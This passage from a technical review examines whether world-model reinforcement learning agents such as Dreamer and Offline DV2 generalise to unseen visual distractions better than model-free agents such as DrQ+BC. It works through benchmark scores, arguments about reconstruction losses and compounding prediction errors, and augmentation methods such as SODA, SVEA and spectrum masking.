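| High, 50% | 10.7 | 19.1 | 6.0 | 66.7 | 82.5 | 1.1 |
| High, 75% | 20.3 | 18.9 | 5.5 | 48.4 | 84.8 | 1.2 |
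| High, 100% | 3.2 | 25.4 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 86.1 | 0.9 |

DrQ+BC does well on any distraction it has trained on. When 25% of its training data contains the distraction, it scores about 77, even at high severity, and with a larger share it scores up to 86.7. The distractions evidently do not hide the cheetah or overwhelm the network. Yet its best score on an unseen distraction is 8.7. That agent scored 73.9 on plain images, so it kept 11% of its above-random score. At low severity, Offline DV2 kept at least 41%, with the minimum also coming from the 25% mixture. Its worst result at that severity is therefore still better than DrQ+BC's best.

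In the 100% rows, the original scene, with its plain background, is also unfamiliar to the agents. DrQ+BC scores 86.6 with the low distraction it trained on and 4.2 on the original scene. Offline DV2 scores 29.7 and 29.4, so removing the distraction barely changes its score.

At high severity, both agents fail and the world model's advantage almost disappears. After training on fully distracted data, Offline DV2 scores 25.4 on the distraction it was trained on, 5.2 on a new one and 3.2 on the plain scene, where it does worse than random actions. Lu and colleagues divide all scores by the clean-trained agent's 28.7, which gives 18% retention on the new distraction. That overstates retention because it includes points that random actions would earn. Measured from the random score, and relative to the 25.4 this agent can reach, retention is 1.0 out of 21.2 points, or 5%. The same calculation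 gives 0.2% for DrQ+BC.

Agents trained on the high-severity mixtures also score lower on the unseen distraction than the agent trained without distractions, at 5.5 to 6.4 points compared with 10.7. Training on one strong distraction seems to have made Offline DV2 worse at handling another, which fits the confused reconstructions described in the previous section.

### How much of this is noise

The distraction tables have no error bars, but for the clean scores Lu and colleagues report standard deviations between runs of 13.0 for Offline DV2 and 5.6 for DrQ+BC. Offline DV2's average clean score is 28.7 over six runs, with a standard error of 13.0 / √6, or about 5.3 points.

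Offline DV2's scores on plain images also vary in a way that is hard to explain except as noise. At low severity, the agent trained on 75% distracted data scores 16.3 on the plain scene, which appeared in a quarter of its training images, while the agent that never saw that scene scores 29.4. If two agents can differ by 13 points in the wrong direction, differences of 5 or 6 points between the other cells mean little, and so does the exact retention figure of 64%.

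DrQ+BC's drop is a more reliable result because it lost 78 points, about 14 times the standard deviation of its clean score, at all three severity levels.

The six runs also used the same recordings. Lu, Ball and colleagues note on the benchmark's dataset page that they used seed 0 for all data generation. Error bars would therefore have reflected random variation from network training, but not from which episodes ended up in the data.

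### Different tasks, data and starting scores

The two agents did not take the same test.

| | Offline DV2 | DrQ+BC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Walker-walk | Cheetah-run |
| Recordings | Random actions | Medium and expert policies |
| Average score in the recordings | 4.2 | 70.7 |
| Recorded steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Image size | 64 × 64 | 84 × 84 |
| Agent's clean score | 28.7 | 79.1 |

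Lu and colleagues explain that they tested each agent on data on which it excels. There is a good case for this, because retention would mean very little if it were measured from low scores. DrQ+BC scores 5.5 on the random walker recordings, barely above random actions, and Offline DV2 scores about 10 on the medium-expert cheetah recordings, no matter how many it is given. Training time may also have mattered. Training the world model on 100,000 steps took about six hours, and the time grows in proportion to the data, so a million steps would have taken about 60 hours per run.

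However, the benchmark already contained data from which both agents learn. On the mixed cheetah recordings, Offline DV2 scores 61.6 and DrQ+BC 44.8, from the same 200,000 steps. On the mixed walker recordings, they score 56.5 and 28.7. A distraction test on either set would have removed most of the differences in the table, leaving only the starting scores and image sizes. The image sizes follow each agent's original code.

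Of these differences, the quality of the recordings matters most, because it suggests another explanation for the collapse.

Random recordings consist mostly of failed states, since an episode continues after the walker falls, so Offline DV2 has trained on the poses that a wrong action leads to. DrQ+BC has trained on medium-expert recordings, which show a cheetah that runs well. If a strange background causes one bad action, the cheetah may land in a pose that these recordings hardly contain, where DrQ+BC has learned nothing useful, and the next action is worse. The score could therefore fall near zero even if the encoder encoded most new images correctly. *Synthetic Data Is Sufficient for Zero-Shot Visual Generalization from Offline Data*, a later paper on the same problem, likewise attributes poor generalisation in such policies to limited exposure to diverse states.

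The tasks also reward partial failure differently. A walker that stands without walking still gets some reward for staying upright, but the cheetah's reward is proportional to its forward speed, so it gets none if it stops. An agent that scores 28.7 also walks clumsily and has few finely timed movements that could be disrupted.

In another experiment in the same paper, Lu and colleagues trained agents on cheetahs with several torso lengths and tested them on more extreme ones. This tests a change in physics rather than a visual distraction. DrQ+BC, again trained on medium-expert data, fell from 71.6 to 43.2, while Offline DV2, again trained on random data, went from 31.6 to 31.1. The world model may help here as well, or a policy with modest skill may lose little under any change. The results can't distinguish these explanations because the two agents were trained on different data.

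That experiment included pure behaviour cloning, which fell from 69.7 to 39.6, but the distraction experiment left it out. DrQ+BC's encoder learns only from the critic's error, so the 2022 result is not evidence about encoders that learn from recorded actions, though people often extend the claim to them.

The experiment shows that a Dreamer-style agent can keep much of a modest skill under mild distractions it has never seen, while a skilled model-free agent can lose all of its skill under distractions of the same nominal severity. It does not show that the world model causes this difference. Lu and colleagues offer the self-supervised loss as an explanation, but such a loss need not involve pixel reconstruction, and they add that versions of Dreamer without reconstruction might generalise even better.

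### Later work on the same question

Few researchers repeated the distraction test. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both used V-D4RL, but only the recordings without distractions. Others tried to make model-free agents more robust. *Behavior Prior Representation learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gave DrQ+BC a pretrained encoder on the same kind of cheetah data. In *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Visual Distractions via Domain Adversarial Training* (2024), Chang and colleagues extended the distracted recordings to more tasks and trained agents to learn features that distractions affect less.

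One result on V-D4RL's distracted recordings is evidence against the claim. *Action Inference by Maximising Evidence* (2023) uses a world model to imitate demonstrations that lack action labels. Distractions significantly reduced the method's performance, though it still beat its baseline. The paper attributes the drop to the reconstruction loss, the same kind of training signal that Lu and colleagues credit for Offline DV2's robustness.

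Wan, Chen and colleagues (2024) report the closest thing to a matched rerun in *SeMOPO*. They trained Offline DV2 and DrQ+BC on the same recordings of the same tasks, with greyscale driving videos in the background, then tested them with colour backgrounds. Scores are averaged over four seeds and scaled so that 0 matches the worst recorded episode and 1 the best.

| Task and recordings | Offline DV2: greyscale | Colour | DrQ+BC: greyscale | Colour |
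| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker-walk, random | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Walker-walk, mixed | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cheetah-run, random | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Cheetah-run, mixed | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

Offline DV2 led on the walker and DrQ+BC on the cheetah, so the ranking depends on the task. Neither agent's score fell when the backgrounds changed. DrQ+BC kept its score even on cheetah-run, where it had lost all of it in 2022.

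This tests new distractions, since both agents had trained with moving backgrounds, and the colour backgrounds were apparently no harder than the greyscale ones. The agents also had different starting scores, and in two cases the weaker agent had no skill that the new backgrounds could reduce. On the walker with greyscale backgrounds, DrQ+BC scored 27 points out of 1,000, while the random recordings averaged 87. On the cheetah, Offline DV2 scored 40 points after training on random recordings that averaged 78.

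Wan and colleagues attribute Offline DV2's weakness to its uncertainty penalty. The seven predictors give differing predictions for a moving background as well as for the body, and the penalty discourages actions in both cases. Their own agent, also a world model trained by reconstruction, separates what it controls from what it does not and applies the penalty only to the controllable part. It scored between 0.50 and 0.78 on the colour backgrounds, ahead of both other agents on all four datasets.

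## The argument that world models are more fragile

Many researchers who build world-model agents regard pixel reconstruction as a weakness. Their main argument is that a loss that counts every pixel equally rewards the model for using its capacity to store a moving background, even if it leaves out a small object that the task depends on. A separate argument is that when an agent feeds its predictions back into its model, one badly encoded image can lead to a series of bad predictions.

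### Counting pixels

Deng, Jang and Ahn (2021) argue in *DreamerPro* that Dreamer devotes most of its capacity to complex patterns that cover a large area. This imbalance can be large in Cup-catch, a Control Suite task in which a cup has to catch a ball on a string.

Suppose the ball covers 4 by 4 pixels of a 64 by 64 image, and a moving background covers 3,500 of the 4,096 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, the ball accounts for 48 values and the background for 10,500. If the decoder leaves out the ball and is wrong by 0.5 on each of its 48 values (on a scale from 0 to 1), the squared error rises by 48 × 0.25 = 12. A barely visible improvement in the background, cutting its typical error from 0.10 to 0.094, lowers the squared error by the same amount, since 10,500 × (0.10² − 0.094²) is about 12.

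The decoder can redraw a static background from its weights alone, which leaves more room in the latent state for the ball. A video background changes with every frame, so the latent state has to encode it too.

Predicting reward should make the model keep information about the ball, since catching it earns reward, but the reward is only one number per step. Deng and colleagues raised the weight of the reward loss to 1,000 for every agent they trained on video backgrounds, and Dreamer still failed.

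### Changing what the model has to reproduce

DreamerPro, the agent Deng and colleagues built in response, keeps Dreamer's reward and KL terms but has no decoder. It makes two randomly shifted copies of each image and compares them with learned reference vectors called prototypes. One new loss trains the encoder to predict from one copy which prototypes the other copy matches. Another trains the latent state to predict which prototypes its own frame matches. A balancing step spreads the images evenly over the prototypes, so the encoder cannot satisfy the loss by treating all images alike.

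Deng and colleagues trained agents on six tasks with driving videos in the background and tested them on other driving videos. On walker-run, a faster version of walker-walk, Dreamer scored 737 with the plain background and 35 with videos. Random actions score about 26. DreamerPro scored 784 with the plain background and 394 with videos.

The agent in *MuDreamer* learns its latent state by predicting future reward and the action that led from one frame to the next. Across 20 tasks, DreamerV3 averaged 739.6 with plain backgrounds and 83.6 with video backgrounds, which used different videos for training and testing. MuDreamer averaged 784.7 with plain backgrounds and 517.0 with videos. Random actions average 47.9, so with videos DreamerV3 kept about 5% of its above-random score on plain backgrounds, and MuDreamer kept 64%. On cup-catch with videos, DreamerV3 scored 28, slightly below random,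 and MuDreamer scored 905.

MuDreamer also has a decoder whose errors do not affect the rest of the model. With video backgrounds, this decoder draws the body in front of a blurred or single-coloured background, whereas DreamerV3's decoder draws the background and loses the body. With plain backgrounds, MuDreamer's decoder reconstructs the scene well. A latent state can therefore hold the pose without a reconstruction loss, which weakens the case for using one. However, predicting rewards works less well when rewards are rare. On a pole-balancing task with rare rewards, MuDreamer scored 582 with a plain background, compared with DreamerV3's 793, and both scored about zero with video backgrounds.

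DreamerPro and MuDreamer change several things at once, so their results cannot show that the pixel target itself causes Dreamer's failure. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and Fox, 2025) comes closer to isolating the target's effect. Its agent, Segmentation Dreamer, receives the full image, including distractions, but its decoder reconstructs only the parts that matter to the task, such as the robot and the object it handles. A mask marks those parts during training, and the agent does not need masks when it acts.

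In an earlier version of the paper, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) report that plain DreamerV3 failed on all six Control Suite tasks with driving videos as distractions. With exact masks from the simulator, the agent scored about as well as a DreamerV3 trained without distractions. The main exception was cheetah-run. Its mask left out the ground, which the agent may need to see to judge contact.

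This is the best evidence for the capacity argument, because the agent receives the same images and only the pixels it has to reconstruct change. However, the masks also provide information about which objects matter, which plain Dreamer has to learn from reward.

Kim and colleagues also used masks from a segmentation model (a network that outlines objects) that they had adapted with a single labelled image. These masks sometimes missed parts of the body, and the world model learned to leave those parts out too. To correct for this, they ignored the error on any pixel that the segmentation model marked as irrelevant but a second mask, predicted by the world model, marked as relevant. That raised the score from 486 to 619 on cheetah-run and from 557 to 730 on walker-run.

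### A conflict between two losses

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MInCo*, blame a conflict between reconstruction and the KL term. They describe it with mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Write $s_t$ for the latent state and $H$ for entropy, which the model cannot change:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln p(x_t\mid s_t)] + H(x_t) \le I(s_t;x_t)$$

$$I(s_t;x_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},x_t)\,\|\,p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)\big]$$

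Better reconstruction pushes the latent state to contain more information about the image (upper line), while a smaller KL term limits how much the new image can add to what the previous state and action already reveal (lower line). These objectives rarely conflict in a plain scene, because most changes in the image follow from the action. A distracting video adds unpredictable content to every frame, and the latent state must encode that content to reconstruct the image, even though the KL term penalises doing so.

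Sun and colleagues looked for the conflict by comparing the directions in which the two losses push the encoder during training on walker-walk with videos. The two directions agreed less than half the time in Dreamer, whereas those of the KL term and the replacement loss agreed more than half the time in their own agent, MInCo. Fifty percent is a weak standard, since two unrelated directions would also agree about half the time.

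MInCo trains the encoder to give two shifted copies of an image similar encodings, instead of reconstructing the image. It also predicts actions from pairs of frames and starts with a very small KL weight that grows during training. On hopper-stand, where a one-legged robot has to stay upright, Dreamer scored 895 with the plain backdrop and 24 with video backdrops, while MInCo scored 884 and 854. Adding only the growing KL weight to Dreamer also clearly improved it, so the balance between the losses explains part of Dreamer's failure.

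### Backgrounds that are easy to predict

The KL term at least penalises the model for encoding an unpredictable background. *Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) introduces a distraction that avoids this penalty. Each background is a 16 by 16 grid of random colours, chosen from 2,500 such grids according to the time elapsed and the agent's previous action. The model can learn to predict the background perfectly, even though it is useless for the task.

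DreamerV3 reproduced the grids very well but often blurred the cheetah or drew background over it, and its cheetah-run score fell from 521 to 158. Hutson and colleagues report that unlearnable backgrounds were less of a problem. This difference favours the capacity argument over the conflict that Sun and colleagues describe between reconstruction and the KL term, because the two should hardly conflict over a background that the model can predict.

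DreamerPro, which has no decoder, still fell from 908 to 40, worse than DreamerV3. Random shifts leave the grid's colours intact, and those colours can be predicted from the time and action, so DreamerPro's losses probably also reward it for encoding the grid.

Hutson and colleagues' agent, PSP, keeps the decoder but weights the reconstruction error by how strongly each part of the image affects the policy. It computes the gradient of the action with respect to each pixel, averages its size over each segmented object, and rescales the results so that they average 1 across the image. Each pixel's final weight is 90% of this value plus 10% of a uniform weight of 1. If the cheetah covers a tenth of the image and only the cheetah affects the action, each cheetah pixel gets a weight of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 = 9.1 and each background pixel gets 0.1, so a cheetah pixel counts 91 times as much.

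PSP also trains its encoder to leave out information about the previous action, which the model already receives separately. With every pixel weighted equally, this change alone raised DreamerV3's score on the grids from 158 to 324, compared with 383 for the full agent.

DrQ-v2, the model-free agent, did better than all of them, scoring 565 with the grids and 736 with the plain backdrop. It kept 77% of its score, while DreamerV3 kept 30%. On hopper-stand with grids, DrQ-v2 averaged 210 and DreamerV3 averaged 5, but each agent had only three runs and DrQ-v2's standard deviation was 354. Hutson and colleagues attribute DrQ-v2's robustness to an encoder that learns as part of the policy. More exactly, the encoder learns from the critic's error, and encoding the grid doesn't reduce that error unless the grid helps predict reward.

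The table compares cheetah-run scores from the four papers that report both conditions.

| Modified agent and distraction | Dreamer, plain | Dreamer, distracted | Modified agent, plain | Modified agent, distracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerPro, driving videos | 840 | 30 | 897 | 349 |
| MuDreamer, driving videos | 729 | 94 | 873 | 318 |
| MInCo, natural videos | 746 | 100 | 825 | 736 |
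| PSP, greyscale driving videos | 521 | 244 | 712 | 409 |
| PSP, predictable grids | 521 | 158 | 712 | 383 |

Dreamer loses at least half its score in every row, but the size of the loss varies widely. The rows also use different versions of Dreamer and different backgrounds. Deng and colleagues note that the suite by Stone and colleagues seems easier than their own setting because it has fewer videos and leaves the ground visible in most tasks.

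### Why reconstruction keeps large features

The same problem appears in image recognition. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) broke small photographs into patterns and ranked the patterns by how much pixel variation they explain. Autoencoders learn the top patterns first. But a classifier given only the top patterns, which explain 90% of the variation, reached 45% accuracy, while one given only the bottom patterns, which explain 20%, reached 55%.

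However, Balestriero and LeCun found that for images without backgrounds, reconstruction and classification rely on much the same features, even when the latent state is only a fifth the size of the image. The plain Control Suite scenes resemble those images, which may be why reconstruction works so well for Dreamer there.

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, work out when it pays to predict latent states instead of pixels. Their latent method gives two altered copies of an image similar latent states, while a constraint keeps the latent states of different images from collapsing into one. For linear encoders they solve both problems exactly. Suppose each feature varies independently, with variance $v$ across images, and augmentation adds further variance $a$ to it. An encoder with room for only some of the features then keeps those with the highest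 scores:

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{v^2}{v+a} \qquad\qquad \text{latent prediction: } \frac{v}{v+a}$$

Without augmentation, $a$ is 0 and reconstruction ranks features by their variance alone. This is the simplest form of the capacity argument. Latent prediction then gives every feature a score of 1, so it does not favour dropping the background either. To do so, it needs augmentation that disturbs the background more than the pose.

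Suppose the pose has variance 1, augmentation adds another 1, and the encoder can represent only one feature. The pose then scores 0.5 under both methods. The next table shows how much variance augmentation must add to the background, as a multiple of the background's own variance, before the background's score drops below 0.5.

| Background variance | Needed for reconstruction | Needed for latent prediction |
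| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | None | More than 1 times |
| 1 | More than 1 times | More than 1 times |
| 10 | More than 19 times | More than 1 times |

Reconstruction is safer when the background varies little, and latent prediction is safer when it varies a lot. Agents trained on more data of the same kind still need suitable augmentation.

Van Assel and colleagues found a similar pattern in deep networks on corrupted photographs. As the corruption worsened from mild to severe, accuracy fell by an average of 25% for a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in missing parts of an image. It fell by 11% for DINO and 12% for BYOL, which are both latent methods.

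Their result for supervised learning is also relevant to model-free agents. A linear model trained on labels learns to ignore irrelevant features once it has enough data, whatever the augmentation, because each label appears with many different backgrounds. A critic trained on varied backgrounds is in a similar position, which fits DrQ-v2's strong result on the grids. The theory assumes that the background is independent of the label, so it does not cover backgrounds that happen to correlate with the label.

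It also leaves out prediction over time. DreamerPro and MInCo use random shifts, which move the background without replacing it, so their success with videos probably also depends on their other losses.

### These agents trained with distractions

None of these comparisons tests how an agent trained on plain images handles distractions. Deng and colleagues and *MuDreamer* use separate videos for testing, so theirs are new-distraction tests. Hutson and colleagues draw from the same 2,500 grids throughout, so theirs is a seen-distraction test. Kim and colleagues also trained a lane-following robot in a simulator with randomly varied scenery, then ran it in the real world without further training. Masked reconstruction improved its transfer, but this is also a new-distraction test.

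Dreamer's low scores in these studies mostly show that it fails to learn the task when a video plays in the background. An agent that scores 35 on walker-run has almost no skill to transfer, so its score on new videos is weak evidence about generalisation.

Capacity also matters only during training. If the background is static during training, the latent state can use its capacity to represent the body. When a new background appears at test time, the model is no longer being trained, so the background doesn't compete with the body for capacity. The encoder may still respond badly to the new background, but the capacity argument is no reason to expect a world-model agent to do worse than a model-free one.

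Offline DV2 coped with one or two mild distractions in Lu and colleagues' training data but scored poorly with Wan and colleagues' many driving videos. The same reasoning may explain this difference, since a decoder can largely store Lu and colleagues' distractions in its weights.

The capacity argument still matters in practice. A robot that learns in a home or warehouse will have moving backgrounds in its training data. Varying the background during training is also a common way to prepare an agent for unseen scenes, and it creates the conditions in which pixel reconstruction works worst.

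### Errors that compound

Park and colleagues make an argument that does apply to agents trained on plain images. In their account, a distraction causes the encoder to produce a latent state unlike any in training. The dynamics model then predicts the next latent state from this one, and each later state from the prediction before it, so the error can grow at each step. In a model-free agent, they argue, a bad encoding affects only a single prediction.

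The growth depends on the dynamics model. If one step of prediction multiplies the difference between two latent states by at most $L$, then after $k$ steps:

$$\lVert \hat z'_{t+k} - \hat z_{t+k} \rVert \le L^k \lVert z'_t - z_t \rVert$$

Here $z_t$ is the encoding of the clean image, $z'_t$ is the encoding of the distracted one, and the hats mark predictions. A wrong encoding does not necessarily produce ever larger errors. If each step multiplies the difference by 1.3, it is 2.2 times as large after three steps and about 14 times as large after ten. If each step multiplies it by 0.8, it shrinks to about half after three steps and a tenth after ten.

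The argument applies to TD-MPC2, the decoder-free agent that Park and colleagues build on. To choose an action, TD-MPC2 encodes the current frame, runs many candidate action sequences through its model and scores them by predicted reward and value. It carries out the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again from the next frame. An encoding error can grow within a plan, but the next plan starts from a new encoding. The error also has to change which plan scores highest to affect the agent's action. If a strange background lowers every plan's predicted score by 10 points, the agent still picks the same action.

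Dreamer imagines trajectories only during training, so a distraction that first appears at test time cannot affect them. The risk comes from its memory, which carries part of each encoding error into later time steps.

Suppose the strange background adds an error of size $e$ at every frame, and the memory keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its existing error. The total error levels off at $e/(1-\rho)$, which is $5e$ if $\rho$ is 0.8, so a persistent background can do more damage than a single frame of it. DrQ-v2 sees only the last three frames, so a brief flash of light no longer affects its input three steps later. In Dreamer, traces of the flash may last longer, unless later frames correct them.

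### Evidence for compounding

Park and colleagues support their argument by removing parts of their agent, VIGOR, which adds two kinds of training to TD-MPC2. The first starts a series of predictions from a heavily altered image and trains each prediction to match the encoding of a lightly altered version of the real later frame. The second keeps the encodings of lightly and heavily altered versions of the same frame close together.

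Without the training on predictions, VIGOR kept 89% of its score under distraction on two Control Suite tasks but only 46% on two Robosuite tasks. Without the training on encodings, it kept 93% on the Control Suite tasks and 88% on the Robosuite tasks. Park and colleagues conclude that keeping the predictions consistent matters most when the visual change is severe.

That reading is reasonable, but the experiment does not separate prediction from encoding. The prediction loss also trains the encoder to handle altered images, so removing that loss weakens both. The same method raised DreamerV3's average score under distraction on the Control Suite from 635 to 768, although DreamerV3 makes no multi-step predictions when it acts. At least part of the benefit must therefore come from better encodings, a more stable memory or a better-trained policy.

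Park and colleagues also point to training with heavy alterations on every image, which reduced the score on the Control Suite tasks to 48% of VIGOR's. They attribute this to errors that compound during training. On the Robosuite tasks, however, heavy alterations gave 62%, compared with 47% for light ones, so the harm did not occur in both sets of tasks.

Among the unmodified agents on the Control Suite, TD-MPC2 averaged slightly less than DrQ-v2 under distraction, and DreamerV3 averaged slightly more. We would expect this order if compounding errors mainly hurt agents that plan, but TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 differ in many other ways, including their losses. A cleaner test would compare one trained TD-MPC2 agent with its planner on and off, since TD-MPC2 also learns a policy network that can choose actions directly from the encoded frame. If compounding errors cause most of the drop in score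 under distraction, the agent should lose a smaller share of its score when the policy network acts alone.

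## The argument that varied training images matter most

A third view is that an agent's ability to cope with unseen distractions depends on how varied its training images are, rather than on a world model or its reconstruction loss. On this view, an agent learns to ignore a kind of visual change only if its training includes examples where that change is irrelevant. A world model is then neither necessary nor sufficient, because a model-free agent can also learn from varied images, and training a world model in front of one plain backdrop doesn't teach it to ignore backdrops.

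Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, give a formal version. An alteration $\tau$ of an image $x$ is harmless if it leaves the value of every action unchanged:

$$Q(x,a) = Q(\tau(x,\nu),a)$$

Here $\nu$ is a random setting, such as which photograph to blend in. A test distraction also alters the image, but its settings are unknown. If the training settings cover a wide enough range, they probably overlap with the test settings, and the agent should generalise better.

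In the two-number image from earlier, the policy's weight on the background stayed at 0.3 because the background was constant. If augmentation gives the background random values during training, that weight adds to the loss. With a variance of 1 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent shrinks the weight by a fifth at each step, to about 0.03 after ten steps. Training a decoder to redraw the altered image has the opposite effect, because the decoder can't do so without those random values. The result depends on the loss as well as the images.

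### Random shift and random overlay

Random shift is the mildest of the common augmentations. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) introduced it in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* as part of DrQ, the forerunner of DrQ-v2. Like DrQ-v2, DrQ pads each image with copies of its edge pixels and then crops it. The crop can take 81 positions, and DrQ draws a new one each time it takes the image from memory.

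Kostrikov and colleagues trained SAC with and without the shifts, using five encoders that ranged from 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. The larger encoders scored worse without the shifts, which suggests overfitting, but all five scored about equally well with them.

Shifting the training images seems to help agents mostly with learning the task. According to *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022), the Control Suite's cameras stay fixed relative to the body, so tolerance to shifts is not obviously useful there. Switching the shifts off after 500,000 steps of cheetah-run even improved DrQ-v2 slightly. Hansen and colleagues write that shifts and crops do not significantly improve generalisation to other scenes.

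Random overlay makes a much larger change. Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, blend each image $x$ with an unrelated photograph $\varepsilon$, taken from a collection of 1.8 million scenes:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

Suppose a pixel on the walker's leg has a red value of 180, the backdrop beside it has 60, and the photograph has 200 at both places. Averaging each with the photograph gives 190 and 130. The leg is still visible, but its contrast with the backdrop has halved from 120 to 60, and the next photograph will produce different values.

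SAC agents trained with random crops had an average score of 521 on five tasks with video backgrounds. Adding overlays to the training images raised the average to 743, though the agents had trained only in the plain scene.

### SODA

Hansen and Wang's main method, SODA, keeps altered images away from the reinforcement learning loss. The encoder learns from two alternating kinds of update:

1. SAC trains the encoder, actor and critic on images with random crops but no strong alteration.
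2. After every second SAC update, SODA takes a batch of stored images and alters each one.
3. The encoder processes the altered image, and two small networks turn the result into a prediction $\hat z$.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the unaltered image, and a further small network produces a target $z^\star$.
5. Training moves the prediction toward the target.

The loss in the last step compares the directions of the two vectors:

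$$L_{SODA} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \frac{\hat z}{\lVert \hat z\rVert} - \frac{z^\star}{\lVert z^\star\rVert} \right\rVert^2\right]$$

It is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles. The policy never trains on an altered image, but it uses a shared encoder that has learned to ignore the alterations.

The next table separates the choice of image alteration from how the agent uses it. Random convolution changes an image's colours and textures by passing it through a network layer with random weights. Scores are averages over the same five tasks with video backgrounds.

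| Strong alteration | SAC | SODA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 521 | – |
| Random convolution | 277 | 583 |
| Random overlay | 743 | 810 |

Random convolution nearly halved SAC's score when SAC trained directly on the altered images, but with SODA it gave a small improvement over no alteration. Varied images can therefore hurt performance if the agent cannot learn its task from them.

### Why strong augmentation destabilises learning

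Hansen and colleagues trace the harm to the critic's training target, which includes the critic's own estimate for the next image. Randomly altering that image therefore makes the target vary randomly. Suppose the reward is 0.9, the discount is 0.99 and the critic's estimate for the unaltered next image is 60. The one-step target is then 60.3. If the critic outputs 50 under one overlay and 70 under another, the target for the same event becomes 50.4 or 70.2. The critic trains on these inaccurate targets and then uses its new estimates to compute later ones.

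A second problem is that altered images are harder for the critic to fit. While its errors on them remain large, those errors dominate the training updates and can make its estimates for unaltered images less accurate too.

Their method, SVEA, computes the target $y$ from the unaltered next image and trains the critic on both versions of the current one:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(f(x_t),a_t)-y)^2\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(f(\tau(x_t)),a_t)-y)^2\big]$$

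The actor trains only on unaltered images and benefits from the shared encoder. ("Unaltered" images still receive random shifts.)

Hansen and colleagues tested the parts separately on walker-walk, using random convolution in training and randomised colours at test time.

| Version | Training scene | New colours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DrQ, random shifts only | 892 | 520 |
| DrQ with random convolution | 560 | 569 |
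| Unaltered targets, critic sees only altered images | 596 | 569 |
| Altered targets, critic sees both versions | 872 | 605 |
| SVEA | 833 | 760 |

Training the critic on both versions accounts for most of the recovery in the training scene. Keeping the targets unaltered adds 155 points on new colours, but that difference is about 1.7 standard errors, since each variant had only five runs and a standard deviation near 145.

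The effect was larger when a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, replaced the convolutional encoder. DrQ scored 920 in the training scene and 94 with new colours, while SVEA scored 918 and 877. Both agents were model-free, used the same type of encoder and had learned the task equally well. This is strong evidence that a world model is not necessary for robustness, at least to colour changes.

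### Masking image frequencies

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Spectrum Random Masking for Generalization in Image-based Reinforcement Learning*, alter the frequencies in images. A Fourier transform splits an image into patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Huang and colleagues observed that each test distraction changes a different range of frequencies, so a network that relies on one range is vulnerable.

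Their method, SRM, transforms each colour channel, sets a random ring of frequencies to zero and transforms the result back:

$$x' = F^{-1}\big(M \cdot F(x)\big)$$

$F$ is the Fourier transform and $M$ is a mask that is 0 inside the ring and 1 elsewhere. The ring's radii are fractions of the spectrum's diagonal. For an 84 by 84 image, a ring from 0.20 to 0.25 removes about 14% of the frequencies, and the agent has to choose its action from the rest. Each frequency extends across the whole image, so SRM does not cut out a limb, as erasing a random patch might.

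Adding SRM to DrQ raised the average score over five tasks from 603 to 833 with strongly changed colours, and from 578 to 754 with video backgrounds. When videos replaced the floor as well, the average rose only from 139 to 227.

In the paper's supplement, Huang and colleagues also varied the shape of the mask. On walker-walk with changed colours, ring masks scored 806, a wedge covering half the spectrum scored 588 and no mask scored 520. A filter that kept only high frequencies scored 136, so whether removing information helps depends on what remains.

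### Adding augmentation to a world model

Strong augmentation is harder to use in a world model because the encoder also supplies the inputs and targets for predicting later states. If an agent blends different photographs into two successive frames, the dynamics model has to predict an encoding that depends on a photograph it has no information about. Until the encoder learns to ignore the photographs, the target is partly random, much like a critic's target under augmentation. Dreamer's decoder would also have to reconstruct the photographs, unless it were trained to output the unaltered image.

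Ha and colleagues' Dr. G removes the decoder. It shifts one copy of each frame and overlays a photograph on another, then trains the encoder to recognise which copies belong together. A similar loss matches predicted latent states to the encodings of overlaid frames. Ha and colleagues note that heavily altering frames makes the relation between successive states harder to learn, so they also train a network to infer the action from two successive predictions. Dr. G scored far higher than Dreamer with video backgrounds, but it differs from Dreamer in both its loss and its training images, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the varied images helped.

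VIGOR uses lightly altered images as prediction targets, a precaution similar to SVEA's. It also heavily alters only half of each batch, though the best mixture depends on the test. With four lightly altered images for each heavily altered one, Park and colleagues obtained 96% of VIGOR's usual score on two Control Suite tasks but only 75% on two Robosuite tasks, where the distractions are more severe. With two heavily altered images for each lightly altered one, they obtained 88% and 87%.

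### Varied videos instead of altered images

Variety can also come from recorded videos. In *Disentangled World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first train a model on videos with changing colours, then use it to guide a world-model agent, DisWM, on another task.

In the first stage, a video model learns to reconstruct and predict a million frames that a DreamerV2 agent collected while learning a different task. The model does this without access to the agent's actions. An extra KL term encourages it to store properties such as colour and position in separate latent variables. This resembles DARLA, which also trained its encoder on varied images before training the policy.

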